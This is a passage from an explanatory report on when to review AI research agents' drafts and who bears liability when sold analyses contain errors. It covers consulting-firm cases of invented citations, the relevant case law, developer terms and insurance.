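If a person can step in only once, the best time is probably after the agent has drafted its conclusion and before it delivers the report. No study has directly compared this with stepping in at other times, but the evidence on where errors arise supports it. False documents did the most damage when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report, and the writing agent introduced most of the citation errors in AI-Q, so a check before the writing stage would miss both problems.

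Reviewing the plan takes less effort than reviewing the draft and prevents wasted work, but the agent hasn't collected any evidence at that point. If an early mistake affects the conclusion, a reviewer should still be able to see it among the draft's supporting claims. The reviewer can also compare the draft with the original question and notice if the agent has dropped the question's twelve-month limit.

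The reviewer should see the draft conclusion, the claims it depends on, the full passages behind those claims and any log of how the agent changed its beliefs. Writing down their own judgement before reading the agent's reasons may help reviewers. The DeepFact specialists had done this, and those whose first answer was right usually kept it when the verifier was wrong. If the reviewer finds one of the four premises false, the agent can still search again before the manufacturer spends $1 million.

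## Who answers for a faulty analysis that was sold?

A client that has paid for a faulty analysis may want its fee back, or compensation for what the mistake cost. Most publicly known disputes of this kind involve large consulting firms that used AI in their reports. Staff at these firms were responsible for the work, so the cases are examples of failed review, not of unattended agents. They still give some idea of what a client can expect when errors turn up.

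| Report | Client and price | Main errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte on a welfare computer system, 2025 | Australian government, about A$440,000 | Invented publications and a false court quotation | Partial refund and a corrected report |
| Deloitte on health staffing, 2025 | Newfoundland and Labrador, about C$1.6 million | At least four invented papers | Corrected citations, compensation undecided in March 2026 |
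| Deloitte on council staffing, 2025 | Wellington City Council, NZ$435,000 | Double-counted staff and old data | Deloitte stands by the report |
| KPMG on AI agents, 2025 | No client | Altered citations and false case studies | KPMG withdrew the report |
| PwC, four Middle East papers, 2024–2026 | No client | False footnotes and sources | PwC updated some citations |

### A partial refund in Australia

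In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients, and Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to errors in the report, including a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. A journalist then asked the department about two books that the report attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed.

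The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI, but only to analyse the system's code. In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said its team had also used AI tools shortly before delivery, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

Deloitte and its client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. Deloitte wrote that it had told the department the nature and cause of the errors. The department replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause. It added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

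The department demanded a refund of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, arguing that this payment depended on a report of professional quality. CFO Dive confirms that Deloitte refunded the money, about 22 percent of the contract's original value. Because the demand was based on the report's quality, the department didn't have to show that the errors had cost it anything. That would have been difficult, since both sides maintained that the corrections hadn't changed the report's substance.

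### A regulator without jurisdiction

Deloitte Canada wrote a ten-year staffing plan for the health service of Newfoundland and Labrador. In November 2025, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported that the plan cited papers that don't exist. According to CTV News, one of them supposedly compared the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers within the province and overseas.

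The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* quotes Deloitte as saying it was "fully responsible for the quality of our work". Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and it stood by its recommendations. But accepting responsibility did not lead to a prompt refund. CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) reports that in March the province was still reviewing its options for compensation. The contract, signed in 2023, contained nothing about AI.

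A complaint to the provincial accounting regulator also failed. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) reports that the regulator found it had no power to investigate because the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that isn't registered with the regulator. The registered accounting firm, Deloitte LLP, had no part in the report. A client that chooses a consultancy for its accounting reputation should therefore check which company signs the contract and whether any regulator oversees it.

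A client may also have reasons not to press a claim. A government that has published a plan shares the embarrassment when someone finds errors in it. The health department has defended the plan, arguing that the invented citations did not affect its forecasting model. Emails that Brake obtained list Deloitte among those who approved a draft of the government's reply to reporters, although the department says it consulted the firm only about a timeline.

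### Errors in the analysis itself

In Australia and Newfoundland, Deloitte could argue that the errors did not change its findings. That argument is harder to make about its report for Wellington City Council, which concluded that the council had 330 too many staff. RNZ (2025) puts the average saving from cutting those jobs at NZ$33.9 million.

Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, reports that Deloitte double-counted employees and vacant roles, used three-year-old data from the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group, and counted part-time staff at full-time salaries. Deloitte overstated staffing costs by NZ$21.5 million. According to council papers, a more accurate surplus would be 284, and that figure doesn't correct for other doubtful assumptions.

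Wellington's mayor claimed that AI had written "large chunks" of the report but did not identify them. The week before, Deloitte had said that it uses AI tools where appropriate and that a person must sign off on all analysis. AI may have had nothing to do with the counting errors, but that would probably make little legal difference, because the usual test is whether the firm took reasonable care, whatever tools it used.

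According to PSA (2025), a union that opposed the cuts, the report also had a disclaimer in its fine print that the assumptions needed validation and that the council shouldn't rely on them for decisions. Yet the NZ$435,000 staffing report was presumably meant to help the council make decisions.

### Reports that nobody bought

Consulting firms also publish free reports, partly to attract clients. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the 45 citations in a KPMG report on how companies use AI agents. Five were accurate, 28 altered the title or other details of a real source, and 12 were too vague to trace or judge. Of the 33 sources GPTZero could identify, 12 supported the report's claims, 7 supported them partly and 14 did not. One source used "agents" to mean people, and another was a 2019 railway press release that didn't mention AI.

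GPTZero sells software that detects such errors, so it benefits from finding them. But organisations in the report confirmed some of the problems. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* reports that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that KPMG had misdescribed their use of AI. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and began an investigation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that neither the AI system KPMG used nor the extent of its use has been confirmed.

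In July, The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026) reported false footnotes and invented sources in four PwC papers, one of which included a web address with a ChatGPT tag. International Accounting Bulletin describes the papers as an aid to winning consulting work in the Middle East. One paper claimed that governments in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia relied on a product PwC was promoting, but The Decoder reports that no evidence supports this. EY had already withdrawn a study of loyalty programmes for similar errors. In November, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported accusations that an Accenture paper contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

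These cases don't show how often sold reports are wrong. Outsiders could find the invented references because the reports were public and anyone can look up a title. A private report on a mineral could contain the same errors for years without anyone noticing.

### From the developer to the client

Suppose the manufacturer buys its mineral report from a consultancy. The consultancy uses a second company's agent service, which relies on a model made by a third. The report falsely states that the country banned exports ten years ago, and the manufacturer spends an extra $1 million on a stockpile.

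| Party | What it may owe | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whatever its terms promise, and honest claims about accuracy | It has no contract with the manufacturer. |
| Agent operator | A working service, and honest claims about it | Its terms tell users to check the output. |
| Seller | Reasonable care, and anything else the contract promises | The contract limits its liability. |
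| Client | Reasonable steps to protect itself | It relied on a professional. |

The details vary by country, and what follows mostly describes English law and the systems derived from it.

The manufacturer's best claim is usually against the seller, under their contract. Unless the contract promises more, a professional must use reasonable care but does not guarantee being right. So a forecast that gave restrictions a 35 percent chance is not a breach just because none followed. Reporting a ban without opening the page that supposedly describes it may well be a breach. If the contract promises expert review and the seller delivers the unreviewed output of an unattended run, the seller has broken the contract even if every sentence in the report is true.

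The manufacturer must also show that the error changed its decision. Suppose the false ban raised the forecast from 20 to 35 percent. The manufacturer would not have bought the stockpile at 20 percent, which is below the 25 percent threshold, so it has a claim. If the forecast would have been 28 percent without the error, the manufacturer would have bought the stockpile anyway. It might then get part of its fee back, as the Australian government did, but not the $1 million.

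Even a buyer with a good claim may recover little. If the report cost $20,000 and the contract limits liability to the fee, the manufacturer gets back at most 2 percent of what it spent on the stockpile. Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts set aside unreasonable limits in standard terms, but judges generally hold businesses to terms they were able to negotiate. In Australia, a statutory scheme for a profession can also limit liability, and Deloitte's letters to the department carry a notice that such a scheme applies.

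### Careless statements and reasonable reliance

Someone who relies on a careless statement can sometimes claim damages without a contract. The leading English case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked a bank whether one of the bank's customers was creditworthy, received a favourable answer and lost about £17,000 when the customer failed. The House of Lords held that a person with special skill can owe a duty of care to someone who reasonably relies on their statement. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

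A consultancy that offers expert analysis for a specific decision is close to the kind of adviser the judges had in mind in that ruling. But if the report states prominently that no person has checked it, a court applying the ruling may find that the manufacturer should have looked up the ban itself before spending $1 million.

Others who read the report have a weaker claim. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to an investor who had used the audited accounts to plan a takeover. If a bank reads the manufacturer's copy and then lends money for the stockpile, its claim might fail for the same reason.

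### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a false statement by an AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia. When Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the flight.

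Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the idea. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

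The ruling makes it hard for a seller to blame its agent, but it has limited use as a precedent beyond that. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case also involved a consumer and a simple fact about the company's own policy. If a manufacturer with a purchasing department relied on a forecast about a foreign government, it would have more difficulty showing that it was reasonable not to check. Its contract with the seller would probably also contain a disclaimer, which the chatbot's answer did not.

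### Regulated advisers and misleading claims

Some sellers owe more than reasonable care. Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser must act in the client's best interest, and a disclaimer can't remove that duty entirely. If the mineral report advised a particular client to buy shares in a mining company, the seller might need to register as an adviser. The publisher of a newsletter that gives every subscriber the same forecasts probably wouldn't, because the US Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that the act does not cover genuine publishers of impersonal advice. Advice on stockpiles, lobbying or factory sites usually requires no licence.

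Rules against misleading claims apply more widely, covering what a vendor says about its product, such as how accurate it is or who uses it. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In independent tests, the detector was 53 percent accurate on general text. A vendor that advertises forecasts as good as a superforecaster's without a scored record to support the claim runs a similar risk. Australia's consumer law also lets businesses claim for losses caused by misleading conduct, so a company that bought an agent because of a false accuracy figure might be able to sue the developer directly.

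### Why EU product liability law won't help

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defects even if they weren't careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

None of this covers the loss from the stockpile. The directive compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used for professional purposes, and its preamble states that purely financial loss does not by itself create liability.

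Its preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice had read the older directive the same way in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). A newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A mineral report is probably closer to the newspaper than to a faulty machine.

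The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Contracts and national law therefore still govern claims for financial loss.

### What the developers promise

Developers' terms leave most of the risk with the user. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individuals state that output may be inaccurate and that users should not treat it as their only source of truth. Users must evaluate the output before they use or share it, with human review "as appropriate". The terms also limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater.

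Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 likewise make the customer responsible for deciding whether output is suitable and whether a person needs to review it. The customer must also warn its own users to check factual statements independently. The terms limit liability to the previous year's fees. Developers revise these terms often, so the version in force on the day of the run applies.

A consultancy with a subscription of $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 from OpenAI under such a limit. It might itself be in breach if it sold an unattended report on a million-dollar decision and human review was "appropriate" for that use. Both companies protect their business customers against copyright claims over output, but they are evidently not willing to accept the risk that a report is wrong.

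### Whether an insurer would pay

A small seller may be unable to pay a large claim without insurance. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the exclusions matter little to the manufacturer. Bad advice falls under professional liability insurance. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, has drafted an exclusion for those policies that removes cover for almost any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI. A consultancy with that exclusion in its policy could lose its cover for the mineral report even if it had used AI only for formatting.

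Specialist insurance also covers losses that occur when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The company Armilla began to offer it in 2025, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. To write such a policy, an insurer needs a measured level of performance as a baseline. A customer service chatbot's performance can be measured, but nobody has a comparable figure for the accuracy of explanations of a ministry's motives.

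### Who should bear the loss?

One view is that the seller should be fully liable. The seller decides whether to check a report and earns the fee, and the client usually can't see how the work was done. Suppose a check of the key claims costs $2,000 and lowers the chance of a mistaken $1 million purchase by 5 percentage points. The check saves the client $50,000 on average, so it is worth doing. But a seller whose liability is capped at its $20,000 fee saves only 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000 on average, which is less than the check costs, so it has no financial reason to do it.

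Another view is that developers should share the loss, because they can fix faults that sellers can't. For example, OpenAI changed how readily GPT-6 Astra guesses, which a consultancy couldn't have done. A fault in a widely used model can also cause similar errors in thousands of reports. The main objection is that the developer doesn't know whether its model is summarising a recipe or supporting a million-dollar purchase. If it had to insure every use, all its customers would pay for the riskiest uses. A large consultancy could negotiate a share of liability in its contract with the developer, but a small one probably couldn't.

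A third view is that buyers should bear the risk as long as the seller is open about what it sells. The clients are companies and governments, and many may reasonably prefer an unchecked report for $500 to a checked one for $20,000. Making sellers fully liable would take the cheaper report off the market. Tom Cooper, a business professor quoted by CFJC Today, thinks governments should assume that consultants use AI and should specify in their contracts which uses are acceptable.

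Disclosure works only if sellers comply. The Australian department had approved one use of AI, but Deloitte used other tools for a different task without telling the department. Disclosure also does not protect people who never agreed to the risk, such as council employees who might lose their jobs because of a counting error.

The case for full seller liability is strongest for cited facts and calculations, because the seller can check them before delivery and a court can check them afterwards. It is weaker for forecasts and explanations, where a court can reasonably ask whether the seller took proper care but not whether the answer was right. A contract could set a high liability limit for errors in facts and calculations and a lower one for faulty forecasts and explanations.

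### Disclosure and records

Buyers and professional bodies have begun to require disclosure of AI use. Newfoundland's new tender form makes bidders declare "all intended or potential uses/applications of AI" (Brake, *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*), and the province may refuse a proposed use or audit it. Alberta asks suppliers to document their use of AI in case of an audit, but Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia had no such rules in March 2026.

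In the same month, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, whose members value land and buildings, made its AI standard mandatory. Members must tell clients in writing beforehand when and why they will use AI, and must record how they judged the reliability of its output. No equivalent body could impose such a rule on all strategy consultants.

To prove that the seller was at fault, the manufacturer would need records of several kinds:

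| What it must show | Useful records |
|---|---|
| What the seller promised | The contract, the AI declaration and any claims made in the sales pitch |
| What the agent read | Dated copies of the pages, because live pages change |
| How the error got in | The log of searches, notes and summaries, with the model's name and version |
| That the seller took too little care | Notes of who checked which claims, and when |
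| That it relied on the report | The memo or minutes in which it decided to buy |
| That the error changed its decision | Its threshold for buying, and forecasts made without the false claim |

The seller or the agent operator holds most of these records, and the manufacturer can't recreate them by running the agent again, because a new run may take different steps and the operator may have since replaced the model.

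New runs are useful mainly for the last row, and one run with the false ban and one without it are not enough. FutureSearch found that one agent's forecasts on difficult questions varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 11 points, so a fall from 35 to 20 percent after removing the false ban could be chance. With ten runs of each version, the standard error drops below 4 points, and a 15-point fall would be good evidence that the false ban changed the advice.

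A court can order a seller to hand over a log only if the log still exists. The contract should therefore require the seller to deliver the log with the report, or to keep it until the time limit for a claim has passed. In England, that limit is six years for most contracts.
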